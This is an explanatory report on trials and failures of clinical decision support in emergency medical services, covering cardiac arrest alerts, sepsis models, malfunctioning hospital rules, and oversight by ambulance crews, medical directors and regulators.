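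The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for confirmed cardiac arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The table compares the model's performance with the dispatchers' across the full set of calls.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

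The randomised comparison did not clearly show that the model's alerts help dispatchers recognise arrests, although its lead of 7.5 percentage points suggests they should. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference of 2.6 points could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. Dispatchers took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, and they began CPR instructions in 65% of calls with an alert and 62% without. The trial did not include survival as an outcome.

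The effect was small partly because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial without alerts. The trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, since an alert cannot help with the others. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise of 10 points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in their earlier study, so it could easily miss a smaller, more realistic benefit.

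Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw a correct alert. Without alerts, they would have missed about 30, so the alerts helped them recognise perhaps eight more. The model typically flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised it, but the gap was almost the same when the alert was hidden, so seeing it hardly sped up recognition.

The dispatchers' reluctance was understandable, because 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false, or between four and five for every real arrest. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool also didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher had no quick way to tell a true alert from a false one.

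If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or 28 for each extra arrest. Many physicians would probably accept that rate, but a service short of ambulances might not. Blomberg and colleagues recommend reducing false alerts and say they should have trained the dispatchers more.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

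A more recent trial had better results, though on a narrower question. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. It covered situations where one ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest risk score, calculated from the call notes and the answers to the nurse's questions.

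The researchers then checked whether the ambulance had gone first to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured by the National Early Warning Score. It had in 68.3% of 660 cases with the software's advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. When dispatchers could see the software's choice, they sent the ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they could not, so the advice changed their decisions.

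The evidence that the software improved dispatchers' decisions is weaker. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 so that the trial could go into a doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that whether the result is statistically significant can depend on the random numbers used to fill in missing data. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the request when the software showed no advice. The trial measured which patient went first, not whether patients fared better as a result.

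The findings on confidence in the trial by Spangler and colleagues are discouraging for protocol recommenders. The software marked its advice red when it was more confident and orange when it was less so. The patient it chose had the worst vital signs in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, so the colour was informative. Yet dispatchers followed red and orange advice almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3% of the time). Spangler and colleagues estimate that following every suggestion would have raised the overall share of cases in which the patient with the worst vital signs was chosen to 72.2%, while following all the red suggestions and leaving the orange cases to the dispatchers would have raised it to 71.8%.

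Several differences from Copenhagen may explain why these dispatchers followed the advice more readily. They asked for it when they had to decide, whereas the Copenhagen alerts appeared without being requested. Following it also required no extra resources, because the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. Dispatchers on their own did only slightly better than chance, so there was more room to improve.

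### No trial of protocol recommenders on live calls

No published trial appears to have tested a protocol recommender on live calls, although a small or very recent one could exist. The study of the Swedish handheld guide came closest, because the guide listed diagnoses linked to treatment guidelines and crews used it with real patients. But the list depended on the main symptom the crew had chosen, and the researchers counted assessment steps without checking whether crews picked the right diagnosis or guideline.

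Most newer work still relies on past records. In the review by Chee and colleagues, 88 of the 106 studies used existing data and only 17 followed a group of patients forward in time. *Advancing a machine learning-based decision support tool for pre-hospital assessment of dyspnoea* describes a model to help crews assess breathless patients. Its developers built and tested it on 6,354 calls from 2017. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Emergency Care*, a review of literature up to August 2025, found 20 studies on triage, early recognition of serious conditions and choice of hospital.

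Randomising advice on live calls is feasible. The trial behind *Comparison of the diagnostic concordance of tele-EMS and EMS physicians*, in Aachen, Germany, was planned for 3,010 patients. When a call needed a physician, the dispatch software randomly assigned either one who travelled to the scene or one who advised the crew remotely. A similar trial could assign calls to crews with and without a recommender.

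### How much an accurate tool can change

The likely effect of a recommender on live calls depends on how crews use it as well as on its accuracy. Let *u* be the share of calls on which the crew looks at the suggestion before deciding. Let *g* be the share of calls on which the crew would be wrong and the software is right, and *h* the share on which the reverse is true. If crews switch to the software's choice with probability *a* in the first situation and *b* in the second, the share of correct choices changes by

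u(ga − hb).

Suppose crews choose correctly on 80% of calls, the software does so on 76.5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then *g* is 0.2 × 0.765, or 0.153, and *h* is 0.8 × 0.235, or 0.188. In the timed trauma experiment, hospital staff who had already decided switched to right advice at a rate of 0.23 and to wrong advice at a rate of 0.06, and these rates serve as rough values for *a* and *b*.

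| How crews use the software | u | a | b | Change in correct choices per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom, as in the UK falls trial | 0.124 | 0.23 | 0.06 | +3 |
| On every call | 1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | +24 |
| On every call, and better at spotting right advice | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | +81 |
| On every call, always following it | 1 | 1 | 1 | −35 |
| Only to confirm a decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Where crews use it only to confirm decisions they have already made, even a perfect recommender would change nothing. Real gains could be smaller than these, because a model trained on crews' records probably repeats some of their mistakes, which lowers *g*.

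Detecting small effects also requires very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain of 24 per 1,000, a trial would need about 4,200 calls in each group, and for the gain of 3 per 1,000, roughly 280,000 in each. A trial with a few hundred calls would probably find no significant difference even if the software produced either gain.

A recommender that works from the crew's speech would avoid some of the obstacles in the UK trial, because nobody would have to open a program and type in findings. Porter and colleagues cite a review of decision support which found that giving advice automatically, as part of normal work, was the feature most strongly associated with better practice. The Copenhagen alerts were also automatic, but they changed little. Displaying suggestions automatically also exposes crews to more wrong ones, and so to automation bias.

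A trial of such a system would need to record the crew's choice both before and after the suggestion appears. Otherwise, a crew that had already chosen the stroke protocol would count as having followed the software.

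## Failures of decision support in routine clinical use

A trial lasts months, but a hospital may use the same decision support for years while software, drug codes and staff change. Protocol recommenders do not yet have a record of long-term routine use. Failures of hospital tools suggest how these recommenders could go wrong, although applying that evidence to ambulances always requires inference.

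### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly. Since 6,971 stays triggered an alert, staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of those 183.

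Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. It added that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The threshold doesn't affect the model's AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

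Epic had reported much better accuracy for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A vendor and a hospital can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether a tool works, because they define the condition differently.

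The model also did poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined its alerts during 2023 at two county hospitals in Houston. In 550 of the 7,183 visits with an alert, or about one in 13, the patient developed sepsis within the next six hours. Over the whole hospital stay, the model flagged 41.5% of the 5,433 sepsis cases, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, so it flagged only about 21% of cases before then.

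These figures count a case as sepsis only if staff ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, so they leave out cases that everyone missed. Tests that score a recommender against the crew's own choice have the same weakness.

The model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A clinician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score could rise after the decision it was supposed to prompt. A protocol recommender trained on finished reports, which already mention the treatments, could fail in the same way.

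### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, after each system had adjusted it. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

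| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new sepsis model outperformed the first version at every site. On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Yet in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

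The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

The last column of the table shows a gap in coverage during the first hour of a visit. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the setting that catches 60% of cases at Michigan catches about 42%. A similar gap would matter more to an ambulance crew, which does much of its work in the first hour.

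None of these studies measured whether the model harmed patients. They show that it gave some warnings late, failed to give others, and raised false alarms. In a hospital where staff ignored the model, the only loss may have been time.

### Too many alerts

Even a good model produces mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. At MetroHealth, 18 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. The model flagged about 11 of them and about 39 of the other 982 (4%), so roughly four in five flagged patients did not have sepsis. In Oregon the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

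The burden looks heavier when researchers count individual alerts instead of patients. Staff at the four health systems would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay credits the model if its score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, but a nurse has to deal with every alert as it arrives.

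People who get many false or redundant alerts tend to start dismissing them unread, which researchers call alert fatigue. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, but Wong and colleagues note that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. The sepsis studies counted alerts but did not measure how often staff ignored a true one, so they show that the conditions for fatigue were present but not how it affected patients. Dispatchers in Copenhagen, whose alerts were also mostly false, missed some cardiac arrests that the software had correctly flagged.

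A protocol recommender could cause the same problem if it buzzed or flashed whenever its top suggestion changed. CognitiveEMS updates every four seconds, or 300 times in a 20-minute call. If the top suggestion changed on 2% of those updates, the responder would be interrupted six times while treating the patient. An accuracy test that gave credit for ranking the right protocol first at any point in the call would not detect these changes.

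### Rules that stopped working unnoticed

In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston when a reminder failed to appear. It should have prompted physicians to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year, because this heart-rhythm drug often disturbs the thyroid. The drug's internal code had been changed from 40 to 7099 more than three years earlier, but the reminder's rule had not been updated. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still triggered the reminder, so the number of reminders fell too slowly for anyone to notice.

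*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four faults. The researchers graphed the history of all 201 active alerts in the system and looked for odd patterns.

| What changed | Estimated effect | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug's internal code | 9,774 missed reminders | Over 3 years | By chance, in a demonstration |
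| A rule for lead tests in two-year-olds | 176,708 missed reminders | 850 days | On a graph, after the rule was working again |
| Software, in an upgrade meant to tidy the code | 859,182 excess reminders | A few days | Users complained at once |
| A drug-classification service, after its server restarted | 69,592 excess reminders | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

The researchers estimated these numbers by comparing the actual number of reminders with the number expected from normal periods. The number of patients affected was much smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

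Users noticed the excess reminders because many were absurd. The upgrade, for example, led the system to recommend a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. But a physician who doesn't see a reminder for a lead test has no reason to suspect that one should have appeared.

The lead-test fault was also hard to reconstruct. Somebody had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule without filling in any values, so the rule never applied to anyone. The hospital's change log did not record the edit, and an automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes. They suspect that a staff member opened the wrong rule by mistake, in which case testers would have checked only the rule that was supposed to change.

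The hospital had built the system itself and corrected the amiodarone rule the day after the demonstration. Wright and colleagues did not determine how many patients missed a test or were harmed.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that one hospital's home-made system was not unusually fragile. In a survey of 29 US hospital informatics chiefs, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. The sample was small, and people who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to respond. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine more cases from various organisations, all involving the codes for how a patient receives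 a drug. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

Staff who notice a fault may not be believed. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes infusion pumps that suddenly stopped receiving the drug's flow rate from the electronic order. Staff reported the fault, but colleagues dismissed the idea that recent software upgrades had caused it. They investigated properly only when the pump data showed over 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months.

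Some evidence suggests that silent faults reach patients. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* examines investigations of delayed diagnoses in the US Veterans Affairs health system. In one case, a clinician had set the software to send notifications only for abnormal results. One laboratory test had no cut-off for "abnormal" on file, so an abnormal result triggered no notification and the clinician missed it.

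### How a recommender could fail silently

The nearest equivalent for the confused man at his desk would be a changed data field. Suppose the agency buys new glucose meters that send their readings under a different name. The crew measures 38 mg/dL, but the recommender's glucose field stays empty and stroke remains at the top of the list, with no visible sign of a fault. A change of units could instead make a normal reading look dangerously low. A reading of 110 mg/dL is 6.1 in millimoles per litre, the unit many countries use, and software expecting mg/dL would process 6.1 as severe hypoglycemia and suggest the wrong protocol.

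An outdated edition of the protocols would be even harder to notice. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* notes that hospitals often neglect to maintain their rules, and that even the most advanced hospitals have trouble keeping them current. If a medical director changed a drug dose in March and the app still held last year's edition, the recommender could rank the right protocol first but open a page with the old dose, and its top-1 accuracy would not change.

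After the restart, the drug-classification service reported that no drugs belonged to the relevant class, although it could no longer determine which drugs did. The reminder software therefore prompted physicians to start aspirin or a similar drug for patients who were already taking one. A recommender that can't distinguish "not heard" from "not present" makes the same mistake when a siren drowns out the word "sweating". In the earlier worked example, that omission was enough to put stroke first.

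Agencies could watch for such faults by graphing how often the software suggests each protocol, as Wright's team did with reminders. This would work well for common calls such as chest pain, but badly for rare emergencies. The drop in lead-test reminders stood out on the graph because the broken rule should have produced about 208 a day. If a working recommender suggests a protocol once a month on average, there is a 5% chance that three months will pass without it, so an agency would need at least that long to become suspicious. It would be quicker to keep a fixed set of test calls, including rare ones, and rerun them all after every change to the software, protocols or equipment.

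### An ordering system that slowed urgent care

Software can also do harm by taking up time, even when its output is correct. In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh replaced handwritten and spoken orders with a computerised ordering system made by Cerner, hoping to prevent medication errors. The hospital introduced it everywhere within six days.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied 1,942 children transferred to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialised care. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced a computerised order entry system, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), about 21 more than expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other known risks, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the system's introduction as before (95% interval 1.94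 to 5.55).

The delays had several causes. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) reports that staff could not enter orders until the child had arrived and been registered, whereas they had previously prepared drugs in advance. A nurse then had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it. Carcillo says in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order could need 10 to 20 clicks when it used to take seconds. If the child's condition changed, the physician might find the record locked because a pharmacist was using it. Nurses could no longer take urgent drugs from the bedside cabinet without an order in the computer.

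These delays make it plausible that the system caused the rise in deaths, but they don't prove it. The five months after the change ran from October to March, when more children may be seriously ill, though a comparison with the same months a year earlier also showed higher mortality. The researchers said their design could not establish cause and effect. An earlier study at the same hospital had found fewer harmful drug events with the new system, so a hospital that tracked only medication errors would have judged it a success.

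Other hospitals did not see the same rise in deaths. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no increase in a children's intensive care unit that used the same product, which they credited to more careful preparation. Stanford Medicine (2010) reported that the adjusted monthly death rate at another children's hospital fell by 20% after an ordering system was introduced. That study also compared deaths before and after the change, so it is no better evidence of cause than the Pittsburgh one.

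The closest comparison with emergency work comes from Minneapolis. Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues, in *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients*, compared 2,974 critically ill emergency patients in the year before an Epic ordering system with 2,969 in the year after. Mortality was 10.3% in both years, and the margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points rules out an increase as large as Pittsburgh's. The share of patients discharged home fell from 66.8% to 64.3%, which could mean that slightly more survivors were left disabled.

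Minneapolis had some of the same delays. Physicians could not place orders until the patient arrived, which cost three to five minutes, and they complained of working with their backs to the patient. But most drugs were already in the room, and physicians could order an immediately life-saving drug aloud and enter it later. Pittsburgh's staff apparently had no such workaround. The two hospitals differed in many other respects, including the age of their patients, so this explanation is a guess. Minneapolis later began registering critical patients before they arrived, and physicians could then place roughly 75% of orders in advance.

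A recommender could slow a crew in similar ways. The responder might have to repeat "thirty-eight" until the speech recogniser gets it right, wait for the list to stop changing, or dismiss a suggestion before opening another protocol. These delays arise on every call, but the software helps only on the few where it corrects a mistake. Under the earlier assumptions based on the timed trauma experiment, a recommender used on every call would improve 24 choices per 1,000. If it also delayed all 1,000 calls, it would do more good than harm only if a wrong protocol were more than about 42 times as harmful as the delay. A crew that can ignore the screen and start treatment avoids most of the delay.

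### Hazard reports in 2026

ECRI, an independent US patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* warns that general chatbots give expert-sounding answers but are not regulated as medical devices. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* describes an example in which a chatbot wrongly approved the placement of an electrode. Following the advice could have burned a patient, but the example is not a report of an actual injury.

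Two other items on the list match older failures. Wicklund (2026) reports in *Dangerous AI Chatbots Top ECRI's 2026 List of Tech Hazards* that ECRI also warns of poor planning for system outages and of new technology that creates unsafe ways of working. A crew could lose both the recommender and the protocol app mid-call in an outage, so the approved protocols need to be available offline.

The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI ranks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily the most frequent or severe. The list therefore does not show that chatbots injure more patients than other technology does.

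### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

The number of reports an agency receives depends on more than how often the software fails:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose crews use a recommender on 50,000 calls and file ten reports of dangerous suggestions. If they notice and report every failure, the failure rate is one in 5,000 calls. If they notice only one failure in ten and report only one in ten of those, the rate is one in 50. Nobody can tell which rate is correct without knowing what share of failures crews notice and what share of those they report. An agency with more reports than its neighbour may simply have more attentive crews.

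The faults that last longest are probably the least likely to be noticed. In the survey of informatics chiefs, 24 of 29 said they had learned of malfunctions from users, who tend to report excess alerts and overlook missing ones. A crew that treats the wrong condition may never hear the hospital's diagnosis, so it would not know there was anything to report.

The number of uses is often unknown too, because lists of incidents from many hospitals seldom include the number of patients the software assessed without trouble. It is also unclear how to count failures, since the broken lead-test rule could count as one fault, 850 days of failure or 176,708 missed reminders.

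Incident reports are valuable for finding out how software fails. To estimate how often it fails, an agency has to review a random sample of calls, including those where nobody complained. If physicians checked 300 randomly chosen calls and found no dangerous suggestions, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous suggestions was below about 1%.

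## Who checks the suggestion: responders, medical directors and regulators

During a call, only the crew can catch a dangerous suggestion, because physicians review calls only afterward. Whether the crew can catch it depends on what the screen shows them, how much time they have, and what the medical director and the regulator required before crews could use the software.

### What responders want and what worries them

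Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 clinicians in June and July 2025: 12 basic EMTs with an average of 2.4 years' experience, four advanced EMTs, and nine paramedics with an average of 14 years. They recruited participants through professional networks and referrals, so the group may not be typical of US crews.

They asked the clinicians what they would want from an AI that was 100% accurate, then sorted the answers into 11 uses. Some were clerical, such as transcribing speech, timing events and writing reports. Others were clinical, such as calculating doses, double-checking a drug before giving it, keeping track of protocol steps and suggesting diagnoses. Suggesting diagnoses is closest to what a protocol recommender does, but the paper doesn't give the number of clinicians who wanted it. The clinicians were also imagining a perfect assistant, so their answers are weak evidence of demand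 for software whose first suggestion is wrong on a quarter of calls or more.

The worries do come with numbers.

| Concern about AI in EMS | Clinicians who raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented output | 19 |
| Extra mental load and disrupted attention | 15 |
| Handling of patient data under privacy law | 13 |
| Lack of human judgement and feel for the scene | 13 |
| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
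| Over-reliance and fading skills | 9 |
| Liability when the advice is wrong | 9 |
| Lost connections and system failures | 7 |
| Surveillance of staff | 2 |

These were open conversations, so a clinician who didn't mention liability may still worry about it.

The 20 responders in the study by Bai and colleagues asked more directly for a recommender. Seventeen were paramedics, and all had at least four years' experience. They wanted software that would remind them of conditions they might overlook, such as a heart attack in a woman whose main symptom is nausea, and suggest protocols without being asked. Nearly all wanted alerts for dangerous errors, such as exceeding a drug's maximum dose, but they wanted few other interruptions. Some preferred a soft tone or a vibration to a loud alarm that might frighten the patient. Most had never used decision support, so they too had to imagine the tool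 they were describing.

Both groups were unsure who would take the blame for bad advice. A paramedic told Hou and colleagues, "if it's wrong, I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". A responder in the other study was willing to use such a tool but added, "I don't want to feel like I have to follow its recommendations". Bai and colleagues want policymakers to define responders' accountability before agencies deploy these systems widely. Until they do, responders may follow the software against their own judgement if they expect trouble for ignoring it, or discard good advice if they expect trouble for following it.

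Neither study observed anyone using a recommender, so neither shows whether crews would rely on one correctly. Correct reliance means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, and we can't tell how often people would do this from what they say about trust. A paramedic who distrusts AI might still follow the protocol named on the glasses when a patient is deteriorating. People who worried about over-reliance were often worried about less experienced colleagues, and they may be worse at noticing the same habit in themselves. Measuring reliance requires simulated calls in which some suggestions are deliberately wrong.

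### Checking a suggestion in seconds, with both hands busy

To oversee a suggestion, a responder needs enough time, the findings behind it, the protocol text that the medical director approved, a way to reject it, and a backup for when the system fails.

Time is the hardest to provide. Bai and colleagues consider it impractical to ask responders to review an AI's reasoning in a time-critical situation, because this could distract them and delay care. They are probably right, but a responder can check the patient without reviewing the model's reasoning. For the man at his desk, a glucose reading tests the suggestion of stroke even if the crew doesn't know how the software weighed his slurred speech. Quick oversight is much less realistic when the only check is a phone call to a physician.

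The findings have to fit on a small display. "Stroke. No glucose reading. Heard: confused, slurred speech" can be read at a glance and lists the missing test before the symptoms. Hou and colleagues likewise recommend showing the clinical findings behind an assessment, with its uncertainty and the quality of the data.

Even a short message competes for attention. Hou and colleagues listed 18 technologies that crews already use, from radios to ventilators, and classified 16 of them as needing both the user's eyes and hands. They suggest using sound as the main channel, with a display as backup. Speech has drawbacks in an ambulance, since the patient may hear the word "overdose", and Bai and colleagues expect some responders to feel awkward questioning a device in front of a patient.

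A partner can do part of the check. Often one crew member assesses and treats the patient while the other talks to the family, and the second could also read the suggestion and the approved page aloud. This stops working once one of them is driving the ambulance.

Crews should not have to do anything to reject a suggestion. If they open another protocol, the software can record the difference without asking for a reason. The device should also store the approved protocols and fall back to them automatically. One EMT predicted that nobody would use a tool again after it lost its connection in the field. Hou and colleagues recommend that core functions work offline and that the software show which input has failed, which would also reveal some malfunctions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

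They go further and propose that software should give no prompts during the most serious calls, such as cardiac arrests, and make active suggestions only on calmer ones. Their stated reason is that clinicians rarely imagined using AI during assessment and treatment, but ten of the 11 wanted uses in their table fall in those stages. A better argument is that crews are least able to catch a wrong suggestion on the most serious calls. But some responders in the other study wanted help on those calls, particularly with sick children, whom they seldom treat. A reasonable compromise would be for the software to give no prompts once a crew has recognised a familiar emergency, and to let the crew ask for help with an unfamiliar one.

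### The safety case and the Welsh ambulance study

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear industry used it first, and UK railways and petrochemical plants later adopted it. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) contrast it with a compliance check, which assumes that a product is safe if it meets certain technical standards. A safety case must instead show that the system's developers have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently.

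The paper is the plan for a study at the Welsh Ambulance Service. The software, made by the Danish company Corti, listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. The operator makes the final decision. The researchers planned 15 to 20 interviews with staff, including operators, paramedics and risk managers, and a safety case built in three steps:

1. Identify what could go wrong in the whole service and how serious it would be, then set safety requirements for the service.
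2. Turn those into specific requirements for the model and the screen.
3. Test the system in simulation, measuring how quickly operators recognise an arrest and act, as well as their workload and experience.

An assessment that starts with the service reveals risks that an accuracy test would miss. For example, callers in Wales may speak Welsh, but few cardiac arrest calls are in Welsh, so the model would have little data to learn from. Sujan and colleagues wanted the developer to argue, with evidence, that the system could handle those calls. The Copenhagen trial also supports assessing the whole service, because an accurate model did not clearly help dispatchers there.

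University of York's *AI ambulance response* reports that the team has described the setting in which the software would operate and determined the safety requirements for the clinical system, which is roughly the first step of the plan. University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* lists a 2023 paper on information governance and a conference talk on building trust. Preston, Sujan and Habli, in a 2025 conference paper, count the project among completed demonstrations. The team does not appear to have published the safety case itself or any simulation results, so the study is useful as a method but provides no evidence that the software is safe. Two of the plan's six authors also worked for Corti, which gives outside readers more reason to want the full safety case published.

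The same method would work for a protocol recommender. The table gives a few invented entries for the claim that crews using a recommender treat confused adults at least as safely as crews without one.

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew follows "stroke" and skips the glucose test | Display that no glucose reading has arrived | Simulated calls with planted errors |
| The speech recogniser mishears a number | Display the number it heard | Recordings from noisy scenes and in several accents |
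| A new meter's readings never reach the software | Warn that the glucose field is empty | Test calls after every equipment change |
| The crew waits for the list to settle | Keep the approved protocols one tap away | Timed simulations with and without the software |

Published tests of recommenders mostly measure accuracy on past records, so they would supply very little of the evidence in the last column. A safety case can still be wrong if it omits a hazard or relies on weak evidence, but it lets a medical director see which claim lacks support and ask for more evidence.

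### What a medical director can do

The medical director approves an agency's protocols, so should naturally also decide whether software may rank them. The approval should specify the software version, the edition of the protocols and the staff who may use it, because a change in any of these can change the suggestions or the harm they do.

Some accuracy targets are too high for one agency to verify. Hou and colleagues suggest more than 99.9% accuracy for drug doses. To be 95% confident that a system meets that target, an agency would have to check about 3,000 doses in a row without finding an error.

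The safest first test on live calls is a silent run, in which the software produces suggestions but the crew doesn't see them. Suppose it agrees with crews on 765 of 1,000 calls, as often as CognitiveEMS did on past reports. Physicians then review the other 235 without knowing which choice was the crew's. They might find the software right on 70, the crew right on 140 and neither right on 25. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 39 hours, and they would show who was wrong in each disagreement, which tests on past records leave open.

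In this invented case, crews that always followed the software would make 70 fewer correct choices per 1,000 calls. If they instead switched to right and wrong advice at the rates seen in the timed trauma experiment, they would make about eight more correct choices. A silent run can't show which result is more realistic, because no crew has reacted to a suggestion. To find out, a director needs simulations and then a small live trial. Bai and colleagues recommend extensive training first, then use in a small group, with the agency fixing any problems there before expanding.

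Once the software is live, a medical director has to sample both the calls on which crews accepted its first suggestion and those on which they overrode it. Suppose crews accept 800 of 1,000 first suggestions and reject 200. Reviewing only the rejections would reveal where crews discarded good advice but miss every case in which they followed bad advice. If 5% of the accepted suggestions were wrong, a random sample of 100 of them would turn up about five errors.

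If crews think the director will use these reviews to hold each override against them, they have a reason to follow the software even when they doubt it. Hou and colleagues recommend using such reviews for learning rather than surveillance, and reporting results for the organisation as a whole.

The director should also decide in advance what would lead to withdrawing the software. Suppose the agreed limit is one dangerous suggestion per 1,000 calls. If the true rate were at that limit, three or more in the first 500 calls would occur only about 1.4% of the time. That result would justify switching the software off, or at least removing the affected protocols from its list. After a vendor update, the agency should rerun its test calls before crews use the software again.

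Withdrawing the software is safe only if crews can still choose protocols without it. Several clinicians told Hou and colleagues in interviews that people under stress fall back to the level of their training. Regular practice without the software would maintain crews' skill and show the medical director whether it had declined.

### United States: why urgency brings a recommender under device law

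The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), gives the agency's current interpretation. It doesn't name protocol recommenders for ambulance crews, so the right-hand column below is an inference from its text.

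| To escape device regulation, software must | A protocol recommender |
|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Probably passes with spoken findings and a single glucose reading, but probably fails with a camera or a stream of vital signs |
| 2. Use medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines | Probably passes |
| 3. Support a health professional's decision without issuing a specific directive | Passes with a ranked list, but generally fails with a single name |
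| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Fails if the decision is time-critical |

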